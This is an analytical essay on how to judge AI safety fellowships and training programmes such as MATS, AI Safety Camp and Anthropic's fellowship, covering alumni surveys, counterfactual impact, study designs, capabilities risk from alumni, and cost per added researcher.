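In 2024 MATS surveyed people from its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, and 72 (46%) replied. Of these, 78% worked on alignment: 49% had a job or internship in alignment or control, and 29% were doing independent research. "Independent research" can describe someone with a secure grant or someone who can't find a job. One respondent had been applying for safety posts for years, and had tried living on short-term grants but found it too stressful.

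A response rate of 46% implies about 157 alumni, of whom 85 did not answer. The true share working on alignment was between 36%, if none of those 85 did, and 90%, if they all did. It was probably somewhat below the 78% among respondents, because people who have left a field have less reason to answer a survey about it, though people with demanding safety jobs ignore surveys too.

By the start of 2026 MATS had trained 446 fellows. It reported that about 80% of alumni worked directly in AI safety or security, that around 10% had co-founded safety start-ups, and that fellows had co-authored more than 150 papers. These figures come from a call for applications that doesn't explain how MATS calculated them. In 2024 MATS said it was looking up every alumnus's job from public information. If the 80% comes from that work, it avoids the earlier survey's problem of missing replies. But "safety or security"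 is a wider category than the alignment work in that survey, so the two percentages aren't comparable. The 10% counts founders, so three alumni who start one company together count three times.

Clay, in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, read LinkedIn profiles instead of sending out a survey. He found 647 people from nine fellowships, including 218 from MATS and 118 from GovAI, and estimated that about 80% of alumni still worked in AI safety. When a reader asked how he had defined safety work, Clay replied that he had no formal definition and had been "eyeballing it a bit". He also used AI tools to extract some of the data, and he calls the result directional. If one in five of the people he counted as working in safety was a borderline case, such as a doctoral student with a single safety paper, a stricter definition would give 64%. The sample may also miss some alumni who left the field,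 because someone who now works at a bank has less reason to list a three-month fellowship than someone looking for safety jobs.

Clay found that 11% of these people did another fellowship after the one he was tracking. The figure was 7% for MATS and 20% for ERA. If two programmes each count the same person as a success, a funder who adds up their totals will count that person twice.

*Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026) found that some organisations publish different placement rates on different pages, probably because they update some pages and forget others. Figures can also differ because they count different things. In May 2026 Business Today's *Anthropic AI Safety Fellowship 2026* reported that more than 80% of Anthropic's earlier fellows had produced papers or other public technical work. Anthropic later said that over 65% of its more than 200 fellows since early 2025 had published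 work from their fellowship. Both figures may be correct, since the first covers more kinds of output and some of the later fellows may not have finished their papers.

Even perfect data on alumni wouldn't show what a programme had added, because programmes choose people who are likely to succeed. In winter 2023–24, MATS told applicants that its ideal candidate already knew the main ideas of AI safety, had experience of postgraduate research and wanted a career reducing catastrophic risk from AI. Many people who fit that description would have worked on safety without MATS.

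### What fellows would have done instead

At the start of that programme, MATS asked fellows what they would most likely have done that winter without it. The most common answer, at 24%, was independent alignment research without a mentor. Another 13% said they would have done such research with a mentor, 21% would have worked at a technology company on something other than alignment, and 13% would have taken classes. So 37% thought they would have done alignment research anyway.

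MATS asked fellows at the start, before they had spent months on the programme, so they had less reason to exaggerate its importance. But the question covered only one winter. A fellow who would have spent January at a software company might have joined a safety organisation in June, and one who planned to do research alone might have given up by March.

One MATS fellow would have gone to the Astra fellowship if MATS hadn't existed, and would have carried on with a doctorate if neither had. If MATS closed, other programmes would take some of its fellows. The field would lose very little if those programmes had empty places, as Zurek found many do. But if Astra, for example, were full, it would have to reject somebody else to make room, and the field would still lose a trainee. A programme may therefore add less in 2026, when there are about 2,000 fellowship places a year, than it did when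 it had few rivals.

BlueDot Impact has tried to separate the people who entered AI safety because of its course from those who would have done so anyway. According to *2022 AI alignment course*, 342 people took the course that year, and afterwards 105 more of them worked on AI safety than before. BlueDot attributed only 20 of these to the course. It thought the other 85 were already interested in such careers and that the course helped them start sooner. A simple before-and-after count would therefore have overstated the number of people the course brought into the field about fivefold.

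BlueDot's share of 20 in 105, or 19%, is also a check on 80,000 Hours' assumption that BlueDot deserves credit for about 10% of its alumni in the field. If 19% held for the nearly 1,000 alumni with safety jobs, BlueDot would get credit for about 190 careers instead of 100. But the 19% is BlueDot's judgement of its own work, and the 2022 students may differ from later ones.

Bringing someone into the field sooner is also valuable, and MATS has described it as the programme's main goal. Julian Hazell of Coefficient Giving thinks he would probably have found his way into AI governance eventually, but says a grant and the GovAI fellowship made him useful much faster. Suppose 100 fellows include 25 who would never have joined the field and 55 who would have joined a year later. If two years of useful work remain, the programme adds 50 years of work from the first group and 55 from the second.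 If nine years remain, it adds 225 and 55. When little time remains, a study that only checks who is in the field several years later could miss more than half of the benefit.

Alumni's opinions of their own papers are less informative. In the 2024 survey, 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. "Possibly" could mean a 10% chance. The most common kind of publication was a LessWrong post. The survey also didn't account for the research that mentors gave up. Among mentors in winter 2023–24, 95% told MATS that taking another fellow would have slowed their own projects.

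### Asking people who are already in the field

Coefficient Giving surveyed people in 2020 and 2023 about what had influenced their careers. The 329 respondents in 2023 included staff of AI companies and policy organisations, and some promising people early in their careers. They named their four most important influences without choosing from a list, so they could give answers such as "my partner" or "inherent curiosity". Sixty per cent named at least one programme or organisation that the foundation's capacity-building team was funding.

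That's a high figure for an unprompted question. The survey is good evidence that deliberate efforts can influence people's career choices. Bergal, who works on that team, says one might expect those choices to be too haphazard for that. The survey also shows that funded programmes were part of the history of many people now in the field.

However, the survey can't show how often programmes succeed, because it left out most of the people they failed to move into the field. Suppose one course teaches 1,000 people and moves 40 of them into the field, while another teaches 100 and also moves 40. Both would do equally well in the survey, although the second succeeds ten times as often. A third course that moved 40 people but put off 60 who would otherwise have joined would also do just as well, because the survey would leave out those 60. To measure success rates and harm, a funder would need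 to start with everyone who took each course, including those who didn't enter the field.

Respondents also had several influences each. Gabriel Wu, who works on alignment at OpenAI, received a copy of *The Precipice*, a book about threats to humanity, on arriving at Harvard. Wu then joined a weekly dinner discussion, attended a long workshop and an interpretability bootcamp, and interned at Redwood. If five organisations each claimed Wu as a success, their combined total would count one researcher five times. Perhaps none of the five made a difference alone, or perhaps Wu would never have gone to the workshop without the dinners. A list of influences can't show which is true. Bergal also chose Wu and the others whose stories she published because she thought they were doing important work.

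### Following the people who just missed out

A better comparison group is the people a programme nearly admitted. Suppose a fellowship ranks its applicants and admits the top 120. Applicants 120 and 121 are probably about equally able and keen, but only one gets a place. A researcher could follow those ranked 81 to 120 and those ranked 121 to 160 for two years. If 60% of the first group and 40% of the second then had safety jobs, the programme would probably account for much of the difference.

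Some of the difference would come from ability, since the person ranked 81st is likely to be better than the person ranked 160th. To allow for this, the researcher plots each person's result against their rank, fits a separate line on each side of the cutoff and measures the jump between the lines at the cutoff. Economists call this regression discontinuity.

The best cutoff for this comparison is in each mentor's ranking, between the last person to receive an offer and the first on the waiting list. According to the unsigned 2026 analysis of MATS data, the empirical track scored every application and sent roughly the top 600 to mentors, who ranked the applicants to their own streams. MATS made about 120 offers. A researcher would learn almost nothing from comparing people on either side of the 600 mark, because few of those just above it got in. If 5% of them did, and a place at MATS raised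 the chance of a safety job by 20 percentage points, the share with safety jobs would differ by only one percentage point between the two groups. Comparing the pairs in the mentors' rankings would avoid this problem, and a researcher could combine them across about 100 mentors.

Drawing lots would be more reliable, because chance would decide who got in. A mentor with one place left could name two people they would be equally happy to supervise, and MATS could toss a coin. MATS would lose little by this, since it has said that the applicants it only just rejects are generally quite talented. The study would need about 95 people in each group to have a four in five chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 40%, and about 390 in each to have the same chance of detecting one between 55% and 45%. If 40 mentors in each cohort had such a tie, three cohorts a year would supply enough people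 for the first test in one year and for the second in just over three. The researchers would then have to wait for careers to develop.

Some people who lose the draw will try again. About 26% of applicants for summer 2026 had applied to MATS before. If 30% of the losers later attended MATS or a similar fellowship, and such a fellowship adds 20 points, the two groups would differ by only 14 points. The researcher can correct for this by dividing the 14 points by 0.7, the difference in attendance rates, which gives 20.

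Neither method would detect displacement. Suppose there are 50 junior posts, and fellows win 30 of them while an equally large group of rejected applicants wins 20. The fellowship appears to have helped ten people into the field, but employers might have filled all 50 posts without it. A good study would also compare the quality of people's work, and ask employers whether they would have left the post empty if they hadn't hired the fellow.

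Both methods also measure the programme's effect only on applicants close to the cutoff. MATS believes that most of its impact comes from its most promising applicants, and no mentor would agree to admit or reject them at random. Funders usually have to decide whether to pay for more places, and a disappointing result would be a good reason not to, though it wouldn't prove that MATS was useless.

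Nobody appears to have done such a study of an AI safety fellowship. Clay called a programme's counterfactual impact the "Golden Egg" and asked for collaborators, and several fellowship leaders told him they badly wanted to know it. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* found no sign that anyone had taken up the question. Kidd has suggested comparing the careers of people from MATS, SPAR, ERA and other programmes over time. That comparison would be useful, but a fellowship that admitted stronger people would look better even if it taught them less.

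Studies of related programmes are discouraging. The London School of Economics group found no clear effect of its introductory fellowship after accounting for application scores. Leaf, which helps talented teenagers explore high-impact careers, got disappointing results from a rigorous follow-up of its 2023 Changemakers Fellowship, according to *Lessons from two years of talent search pilots*. Leaf then gave residential programmes a lower priority and turned to online ones. Its evidence for the online programmes was application numbers, engagement and participants' accounts of their plans, which is much weaker than the evidence against the residential programme. Teenagers and research fellows are very different, so MATS could easily do better. But funders should expect some well-liked programmes to do badly in rigorous tests.

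MATS could start measuring what it added without running a lottery. In winter 2023–24 it lacked the money to admit as many fellows as its mentors wanted. If it still has the mentors' rankings, it could find out what happened to the people it would have admitted with more funding. Clay looked up 647 people for a small summer project, so this might take a few weeks. MATS should use the same public information for fellows and rejected applicants, and whoever decides what counts as safety work shouldn't know which group each person was in.

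### Alumni who make AI more powerful

Training can do harm if it leads people to work on capabilities research. Estimates of how many alumni do so vary, partly because they are based on different measures.

| Source | People covered | Number in capabilities work |
|---|---|---|
| MATS alumni survey, 2024 | 72 who replied in time | 1 (1.4%) |
| The same survey with two late replies | 74 | 3 (4.1%) |
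| Clay's LinkedIn profiles | 647 from nine fellowships | About 30 (4.5%) |
| Kidd, 2026 | MATS alumni | One for every eight in safety roles |

MATS considers the 4.1% misleading, because it adds two late replies from people in capabilities and leaves out the other late replies. But alumni who went into capabilities might prefer not to tell a safety programme. Clay counted everyone at a leading AI company who wasn't explicitly on a safety team, which could include lawyers and misses capabilities researchers at smaller firms. Kidd's figure draws on MATS's records of alumni's careers over time. If 80% of alumni are in safety, that figure implies that about 10% are in capabilities, several times the proportion in the original survey.

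One defence of these numbers is that the safety field is small, so each new researcher makes a larger proportional difference there. Someone on LessWrong imagined 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, a ratio of ten to one. If MATS added 500 people to each group, the ratio would fall to seven to one (10,500 to 1,500). The balance would therefore improve even if half of all fellows went into capabilities, a share the writer thought very pessimistic.

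A better ratio doesn't guarantee a safer world, though. A programme that added 5,000 people to capabilities and 1,000 to safety would also improve the ratio, to 7.5 to one, but AI might advance much faster. If progress in each field depends on the logarithm of its number of researchers, adding 500 people to each raises safety progress by ln(1.5), or 0.405, and capabilities progress by ln(1.05), or 0.049. The programme then does more good than harm unless a unit of capabilities progress does over eight times as much harm as a unit of safety progress does good. Some people who expect disaster from advanced AI would say the harm is that large.

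In 2023, writing for MATS, Kidd estimated that one additional typical fellow working on safety would offset the harm from five to ten additional typical capabilities researchers. He thought that most capabilities researchers did harmless work, such as image generation, and that safety had more easy problems left to solve. By 2026 he thought the figure was closer to 100, though he didn't consider ten unreasonable. With eight alumni in safety for every one in capabilities, figures of ten to 100 would make the benefit 80 to 800 times the harm.

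That comparison counts every safety researcher as a benefit of MATS, including those who would have joined the field anyway. Suppose instead that MATS added only 25 of the 80 safety researchers but all ten capabilities researchers. If ten capabilities researchers cancel out the work of one safety researcher, the benefit would still be 25 times the harm. MATS would do net harm only if one capabilities researcher cancelled out the work of more than two and a half safety researchers. The calculation is reassuring about typical researchers, but it is little help in estimating the harm from an exceptional one who makes a breakthrough in capabilities.

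MATS may also take people away from capabilities work. Kidd argued in 2023 that most of its fellows would have ended up in AI or machine learning anyway, since the median fellow was a graduate student in a technical subject. Of the fellows who started that winter, 21% expected that without MATS they would work at a technology company on something other than alignment, and one mentioned becoming a research engineer at an AI lab. If ten fellows would have gone into capabilities without MATS and ten do so with it, MATS has not increased the number of people working on capabilities.

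However, job titles are an unreliable guide to harm, because safety research can help companies build stronger AI. One critic distinguished methods that keep present AI under control from methods that would still work on AI far more intelligent than people. Better methods of the first kind let companies give their models more powerful roles. If companies always go slightly further than the methods can justify, the research makes AI more useful and more dangerous without solving the harder problem of controlling far more intelligent AI. The critic used to believe an extreme version of this argument but no longer does, and thinks MATS's emphasis on present AI isn't obviously a mistake. A funder who finds the argument convincing should look at what fellows work on, because a high placement rate in safety jobs wouldn't show that a programme had avoided this harm.

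A programme's name isn't a reliable guide either. Business Today reported that Anthropic's fellowship now has tracks in reinforcement learning and in machine-learning systems and performance, alongside safety, security, and economics and policy. Someone who learns to train large models efficiently could use the skill for safety research or to advance AI capabilities. A funder comparing this fellowship with others should ask for each track's outcomes separately.

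### Whether field-building helped start the AI companies

One critic made a more serious charge: that efforts to interest people in existential risk led, loosely speaking, to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The critic wrote that field-building has probably been strongly harmful so far if those companies count, but wasn't sure they should.

Bergal replied that anyone who blames field-building for speeding up the AI companies must also credit it with the whole movement to prevent catastrophe. She doubts that AI would have arrived late enough without field-building for society to make good use of the extra time. She thinks people would have faced the same dangers with less understanding and less time to prepare. She also expects any further acceleration from field-building to be much smaller, because so much money and talent now go into AI for other reasons.

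Habryka thinks it is plausible, but not obvious, that field-building has done net harm. He sees a benefit in the field's long public record of worrying about AI for altruistic reasons before that was fashionable. People now look to that record when deciding what to do about AI, and he thinks this may outweigh the damage done by speeding up AI companies.

Neither of them measured any of this, and Bergal's job is to fund field-building. Her last point is the most useful for a funding decision now. In the 2010s, a conversation about AI risk might have helped inspire one of the first companies of its kind. A fellowship in 2027 sends people into an industry that already has huge budgets and thousands of researchers, so it would have to do something remarkable to speed up AI as much. Even if past field-building did great harm, a 12-week programme today could still do good.

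Habryka mainly worries that some field-building undermines the rest. He asks whether a programme puts people where they will be rewarded for building more powerful AI or gaining power themselves, or for helping others understand the situation accurately. By that standard, a fellowship that sends half its alumni to AI companies is doing badly, even if they all join safety teams, whereas MATS would regard that result as a success. A funder should decide whether it agrees with Habryka before looking at placement figures, because otherwise it will be tempted to call any result a success.

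Bergal accepts that field-building can do other kinds of harm. It can misrepresent important ideas to the public, put off people who might have been sympathetic, or give power to people who go on to damage the field. Her example of someone who did serious damage is Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, which financed the Future Fund. A survey of alumni would not detect these kinds of harm.

A programme can also harm its fellows, and in 2024 MATS asked alumni about this. One felt out of place in the AI safety community afterwards and became less involved, which they blamed only partly on MATS. Another had slightly damaged their relationship with their doctoral supervisor by leaving for a while to work on something unrelated. A third probably wouldn't have gone into technical research without MATS and was less than 70% sure that the change was for the better. Many others reported no harm.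 The people with the worst experiences may not have replied, so a programme should seek out those who left early.

### Many trainees in a few subjects

A programme that fills every post with excellent people can still weaken the field if it trains too many of them in the same subject. To find out what fellowships teach, Garg collected projects and mentor streams from the public lists of MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp, and labelled each with its research themes (*AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, 2026). Garg, who has been applying for research jobs in AI safety, describes each project as a bet by the senior researcher who offers it.

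Counting projects shows which subjects mentors want to pursue, but not how many people end up working on each. MATS's largest stream has dozens of mentors, while a project at AI Safety Camp may have a team of four. A list that counts each as one entry will understate the larger stream's influence. A funder should weight each entry by its number of fellows, then check what those fellows are doing two years later.

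For a rough count of this kind, 52% of the presentations at the end of MATS's winter 2023–24 programme were on interpretability, compared with only about 35% of the safety papers that Silva counted. MATS was training about 60 people at a time in a field that it estimated had about 500 technical researchers. When it chose mentors, it considered whether universities already supplied them with students.

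One cohort makes little difference to the field's mix of research topics, but several can. Suppose 150 of the field's 500 researchers, or 30%, worked on interpretability. If all 63 fellows joined the field and 52% of them worked on interpretability, its share would rise to about 32%. After five such cohorts, it would be about 38%.

Fellows concentrated in one subject can help one another and share software, and a subject with many good mentors can train people well. Suppose there are five research agendas, each with an independent 20% chance of being useful. If 100 fellows all work on one agenda, there is a 20% chance that their work is useful. If 20 work on each, the chance that at least one group's work is useful rises to 67%. The average number of fellows on a useful agenda is 20 in both cases, so spreading them out is better if the first 20 people on an agenda achieve more per person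 than the next 80 would.

That is likely when hardly anyone works on an agenda, as long as 20 people are enough to make progress. A funder could limit the extra places it pays for to neglected subjects. But it should first find mentors who know those subjects and employers who will hire the fellows afterwards, or the fellows may return to interpretability when they need a job.

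## Cost a programme against the alternatives

A fellowship that costs $50,000 per participant may cost $200,000 or more for each researcher it adds to the field, because some participants leave and others would have become researchers anyway. A funder can calculate the figure like this:

cost per added researcher = (money per participant + value of mentor time) ÷ (share who work in the field × counterfactual share)

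Suppose a programme costs $50,000 per participant, mentors' time is free, and 80% of participants go on to work in the field. If 30% of those people would not have entered it without the programme (the counterfactual share), the programme adds 24 people to the field for every 100 participants, at about $208,000 each. The figure is $625,000 if the counterfactual share is 10%, and about $104,000 if it is 60%. Halving a $15,000 stipend would lower any of these figures by only 15%, so the counterfactual share matters much more to a funder than the stipend, but no fellowship has properly measured it.

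### A price for mentors' time

Mentors' time counts against a programme if they would otherwise spend it on good research. Mentoring at MATS takes one to two hours a week, according to Longterm Wiki. At two hours, a fellow takes up 24 hours of a mentor's time over 12 weeks, and reading applications and interviewing might add nine more.

Those 33 hours are hard to value. A researcher who earns $1 million a year, including shares, and works 2,000 hours makes $500 an hour. The median MATS mentor in 2023–24 thought research management had saved them four hours and valued it at $3,000, which suggests an hour is worth about $750. An hour from someone whose research is exceptionally important might be worth $2,000.

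| Counterfactual share | Mentor time free | $750 an hour | $2,000 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $625,000 | $934,000 | $1,450,000 |
| 30% | $208,000 | $311,000 | $483,000 |
| 60% | $104,000 | $156,000 | $242,000 |

If a fellow's experiments are worth 33 hours of the mentor's own work, the first column is the right one.

### What fellowships, doctorates and schools cost

While raising money for the 2026 programmes, Kidd put the cost of each additional MATS fellow at $40,800. That summer each fellow got a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing, which leaves $13,800 for 12 weeks of housing, meals, travel and staff support. This is tight for Berkeley or London, so the $40,800 probably leaves out costs that MATS has to pay anyway, such as its directors' salaries. It is still the right figure for a funder considering ten more places at MATS, but someone starting a new fellowship should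 expect to pay more.

Costs are also rising quickly. For winter 2027, MATS offers each fellow $6,400 a month and a computing budget of up to $16,000 a month on technical tracks. Over three months that is up to $67,200 before housing, compared with $27,000 in summer 2026. Most of the increase is for computing, and some fellows won't spend the maximum.

The extension can cost more than the main programme. About 75% of MATS fellows stay on for at least six months. If each extra month costs $10,000, the extension adds an average of $45,000 per fellow and raises the total from $40,800 to $85,800. If 80% of fellows work in the field and the counterfactual share is 30%, the cost per added researcher rises from $170,000 to about $358,000.

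Anthropic pays its fellows $3,850 a week and provides about $15,000 a month for computing, or roughly $125,000 per fellow over four months, excluding benefits, desks and mentors. At the same rates, each added researcher costs $521,000. To match the $50,000 programme's $208,000 per added researcher, the fellowship would need a counterfactual share of 75%. But Anthropic covers the cost, and in return it gets research and time to assess possible recruits. It made full-time offers to over 40% of the fellows in its early cohorts, and Business Today later reported a range of 25% to 50%. A philanthropic funder can treat such a programme as nearly free, and should ask whether its own fellowship would reach people the company wouldn't take.

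Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* puts the cost of a doctorate at roughly $60,000 a year in early 2024, or $300,000 over five years. With the same two shares, that is $1.25 million per added researcher. But the student does research during the doctorate, and a government or university often pays. A safety funder might only have to pay enough to change the student's subject.

Nobody has priced a school for AI safety researchers. Suppose one costs $20,000 a year for 13 years, or $260,000 per pupil. It is hard to predict what a ten-year-old will do at 23, so perhaps 20% of pupils become safety researchers, and perhaps 80% of those would not have done so otherwise. Each added researcher then costs about $1.6 million. If half the pupils became safety researchers, the cost per added researcher would fall to $650,000, still three times the figure for the $50,000 fellowship.

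### Training someone or hiring someone

A funder pays for training once but pays a salary every year, so the two are easier to compare per year of added work. Arb Research found that salaries ranged from $60,000 for a junior independent researcher to $200,000–$300,000 for technical staff at private organisations, not including shares. These are 2024 figures, and pay has probably risen since.

This example assumes a salary of $250,000 a year and nine years left, of which a new fellow can work eight. Training costs $208,000 and eight years' pay costs $2 million, which works out to $276,000 per year of added work. Hiring an experienced person costs $250,000 a year, but hires have a counterfactual share too, because an organisation that recruits from another safety group adds nobody to the field. If 70% of its hires would otherwise have worked outside AI safety, each added year costs $357,000.

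With nine years left, hiring is cheaper only if more than 91% of hires are new to the field. With two years left, the fellow works for only one, at a cost of $458,000, and hiring is cheaper if more than 55% of hires are new. This assumes that the fellow and the experienced hire do equally good work and that the hire starts immediately. Experienced people usually do better work, but those from outside the field need some months to learn it.

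The comparison is very different if someone else pays the fellow's salary, because the funder then pays $208,000 for eight years of work, or $26,000 a year.

### Arb's assessment of AI Safety Camp

The lowest published estimate for a research programme comes from Arb's study of AI Safety Camp, which is part-time and online. Arb looked up 101 participants from three camps. Of these, 21 had published nothing on AI before the camp but had published something afterwards, excluding the camp project and any follow-up work. Arb then removed those who already had research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight people, or 7.9% of the 101, whose careers the camp had plausibly changed.

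Arb also surveyed every past participant, and four of the 24 who replied thought the camp had been pivotal. That is 17% of those who replied, but if the camp changed nobody else's career, the true rate is 1.6% of all 249 participants. Arb estimated the true rate at 5% to 10%, with 70% confidence. The organisers proposed to spend between $60,000 and $300,000 a year on about 100 participants.

| Annual budget | Cost per new researcher at 10% | At 5% |
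|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $6,000 | $12,000 |
| $300,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 |

Even the highest of these figures is well below $208,000, but there are reasons to be careful with them. With only eight people out of 101, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 15%. Someone who publishes one paper may not stay in the field. The camp's organisers commissioned the study, and Arb Research later added a note that two of its directors had attended the camp. One of them, Gavin Leech, appears in the study as a typical researcher the camp produced. Sam Holton led the study and investigated independently, although the directors and organisers could comment on a draft.

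The budget also leaves out most of the participants' time. At $3,000 or less per participant, the camp can't pay people much for their work. If each gives 120 hours and 5% to 10% become researchers, the camp uses 1,200 to 2,400 hours per new researcher. At $30 an hour, that time is worth $36,000 to $72,000, more than the camp itself spends per new researcher in most of Arb's cases. Participants may enjoy the work or learn from it, so this isn't all a loss.

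Arb compared the cost of training a new researcher, about $40,000, with that of a year's grant to an existing one, about $80,000. It took the second figure from the Long-Term Future Fund, which is now closing. Holton guessed that adding a researcher was the better use of the money, mainly because a company or government might pay for the person's later work. If the same funder has to pay for that work, a newcomer's first year of research costs it $120,000, compared with $80,000 for a year from an existing researcher. Arb said a funder short of money might do better to support established researchers.

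Ryan Kidd objected to the whole comparison. He argued that a funder can't give $80,000 to a good independent researcher unless something has first produced one, and that many grantees later went to MATS because they needed more help. Some people had attended AI Safety Camp before MATS. Kidd suggested judging each programme by how well it does its own part of the job, and funding whichever part limits the flow of people. Holton agreed that programmes at different stages complement each other. One of the camp's organisers disliked the idea of stages, because people take part in the camp at many points in their careers. For example, one person led a project one year and joined someone else's as a participant the next.

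Kidd is right that we can't rank the two programmes by cost per researcher. Suppose a camp spends $300,000 preparing ten people for a fellowship, which then spends $500,000 on them and turns five into researchers. The camp can claim a cost of $60,000 per researcher and the fellowship $100,000, but together they spent $160,000 per researcher. If the fellowship is full, doubling the camp's budget adds no researchers. If the fellowship has empty places because it lacks good applicants, doubling the camp's budget might add five more, provided the funder also pays for the extra fellowship places.

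### Adjusting for who does the work, and when

A researcher who starts next year is worth more than one who starts in ten years. The Center for AI Safety tried to allow for this in *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* by counting quality-adjusted research years. One such year is a year's work, done now, by an average machine-learning scientist on a subject as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making models hard to fool). The Center gives more weight to abler people and more relevant subjects, and takes off 20% for every year of delay.

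| Spending | Quality-adjusted years per $1 million |
|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship for teenagers | 4.7 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | 19 |
| Five years of a doctoral student's research | 35 |
| Student group at a top university | 140 |
| One year of a talented scientist's research | 170 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | 340 |

The Center calls its inputs first-pass guesses, and it didn't check those for Atlas with the fellowship's main organisers. Its model gave Atlas 340 years per $1 million before adjusting for delay, dropping out and early-career inexperience, about 70 times the adjusted figure. The same adjustments could sharply reduce the estimate for a school, whose pupils would start research even later.

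The doctoral student's low score comes mostly from two assumptions in the Center's model. First, the model counts a student as a tenth of a scientist. If a student were worth half a scientist, the score would rise to about 174 and match the scientist's. Second, the model leaves out everything the student does after the funding ends, and that later career is the main reason to fund a doctorate as training.

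Holton put AI Safety Camp on the same scale by assuming that each new researcher costs $30,000 and does ten quality-adjusted years of work. That gives 333 years per $1 million, almost the same as the figure for undergraduate stipends. But at a discount of 20% a year, even an endless career counts as only five years. To reach ten quality-adjusted years, the camp's alumni would have to be twice as able as the average researcher, or work on subjects twice as relevant.

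### Recruiting an equal

In what Bergal calls the naive case, a researcher can double her impact by recruiting someone as good as herself. This argument doesn't depend on any of these prices, but Bergal notes that it does depend on how good the researcher's own work would have been and how easily she can persuade people as talented as she is. It also requires that the recruits wouldn't have joined anyway.

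Suppose a researcher gives up a year to run a programme, and five people enter the field through it. If 30% of them wouldn't have entered otherwise, 60% of those find useful work, and they are half as good as she is, the programme adds the equivalent of 0.45 of a researcher like her. If each recruit has eight useful years, the field gains 3.6 years of work like hers for the one she gave up. If each has only one, it gains less than half a year, and she should have stayed in research.

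Recruits who become recruiters can multiply the effect again, but somebody still has to do the research. The argument can also fail if a programme run by an exceptional researcher attracts ten people who can't do the research she did.

Bergal's wider claim is that many of the people safety organisations are now hiring would do more good in field-building. This is her own judgement, and she says she has no rigorous way to compare the two. In 2021, when she divided her time between technical grants and field-building, she thought the field-building team was having several times as much impact, perhaps ten times. She now thinks technical grantmaking has much better opportunities than it did then, so field-building's advantage may have shrunk.

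Buck Shlegeris of Redwood didn't know how many of these new hires could do the job, though he thought those who could should seriously consider it. Running a good programme takes some mix of enterprise, social skill and organisation, and many excellent researchers have none of these. His colleague Ryan Greenblatt agreed that the field does too little of this work, but wanted researchers to do more of it alongside their research. That seems a safer way to test Bergal's claim, because a researcher can spend a day a week on a programme and find out whether she is good at it before giving up her job.

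### When money is plentiful

Philanthropists could already pay for every fellowship place. At $50,000 each, fellowships for the 2,500 people who might finish one in 2026 would cost $125 million. Bergal's team alone gave away more than $150 million in 2025, though it also supports courses, conferences and student groups.

Other parts of the field can now use money on the same scale. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* reports that four people who make grants on Manifund's behalf gave $143,000 in 2023 to start Timaeus, a research group founded by MATS alumni. Timaeus later merged with another organisation, Resolution, and won $160 million from Coefficient Giving, enough to pay for 3,200 fellowship places. It was the foundation's largest AI safety grant. Manifund chose this example because it went well, but it shows that a funder with a large budget doesn't have to spend it on training.

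Far more money may be coming from Anthropic, which went public in November 2026. According to UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, TechCrunch estimates that the company's own charitable fund holds shares worth about $80 billion, that employees have pledged about $23 billion, and that the company will add about $53 billion to match their gifts. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that the seven founders have also promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price. The $156 billion and the $112 billion may overlap, so adding them could count some money twice.

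Much of this money will go to other causes. The company fund's first commitment is $200 million to study how AI affects workers, and charities for global health and animal welfare hope to receive some of the employees' gifts. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the value of all these promises depends on the share price.

Fellowships could not absorb even 1% of $156 billion. Spread over ten years, that 1% would pay for about 3,100 extra places a year. At 2.4 fellows per mentor per year, the rate at MATS, those places would need 1,300 mentors, in a field of perhaps 2,000 people.

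When money is plentiful and mentors are scarce, a funder should put a higher price on a mentor's hour. One programme might use $50,000 and 33 mentor hours per fellow, while another spends $80,000 per fellow to hire more research managers and tutors but uses only 15 mentor hours. If a mentor's hour is worth $750, the first costs about $75,000 per fellow in total and the second $91,000. At $3,000 an hour, the first costs $149,000 and the second $125,000. The second programme is the better choice once an hour is worth more than about $1,700, as long as its fellows do equally well.

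Expected new money is also a reason to give sooner. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports an argument by Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting pandemics, that if a cause will have much more money next year, a dollar given now is worth more. This applies especially to training, because a fellowship that starts now will have graduates by the time the new donors are looking for people to fund.

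FTX's Future Fund suddenly increased the money available for AI safety, and people left their jobs to start new organisations. When FTX collapsed, that money disappeared, and more people were competing for about as much funding as before. One observer guesses that perhaps hundreds made career moves they would have regretted. A funder can avoid repeating this by promising a new programme two years of funding from money the funder already has.

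The best use of a donation also depends on what the new money is unlikely to fund. Several people expect Anthropic's shareholders to favour technical research, and private foundations such as Coefficient Giving's main backer can't pay for political campaigns. Coefficient Giving has estimated that the opportunities it recommends to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as its own marginal spending on AI safety. An individual who can legally fund lobbying may therefore do more good that way than by paying for one more fellowship place.

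### What money can't buy quickly

A programme can buy computing and housing within weeks. Hiring grantmakers takes longer, but Coefficient Giving seems to have done it in about a year. According to Julian Hazell, its technical safety team tripled its staff and increased its grants from $40 million in 2024 to over $140 million in 2025, and the grants did no less good per dollar. That last claim is the foundation's judgement of its own grants. It also said a shortage of qualified senior candidates had slowed its hiring.

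A programme might also buy some mentors' time. For a researcher who costs $1 million a year, one day a week would cost $200,000 and provide 400 hours a year, enough for 12 fellows at under $17,000 each. A university or non-profit might accept that offer, but a company valued at more than $1 trillion has little reason to, unless it wants the fellows itself.

Supervising a graduate in their first year of work costs more than the fellowship. At three hours a week for 48 weeks, a new employee takes 144 hours of a senior researcher's time. At $750 an hour that is $108,000, more than twice the $50,000 cost of the fellowship, and the employer has to pay it. A funder with $5 million could pay for 100 fellowship places and leave supervision to employers, or pay for 50 places and use the other $2.5 million to free senior researchers to manage about 23 of the graduates for their first year.
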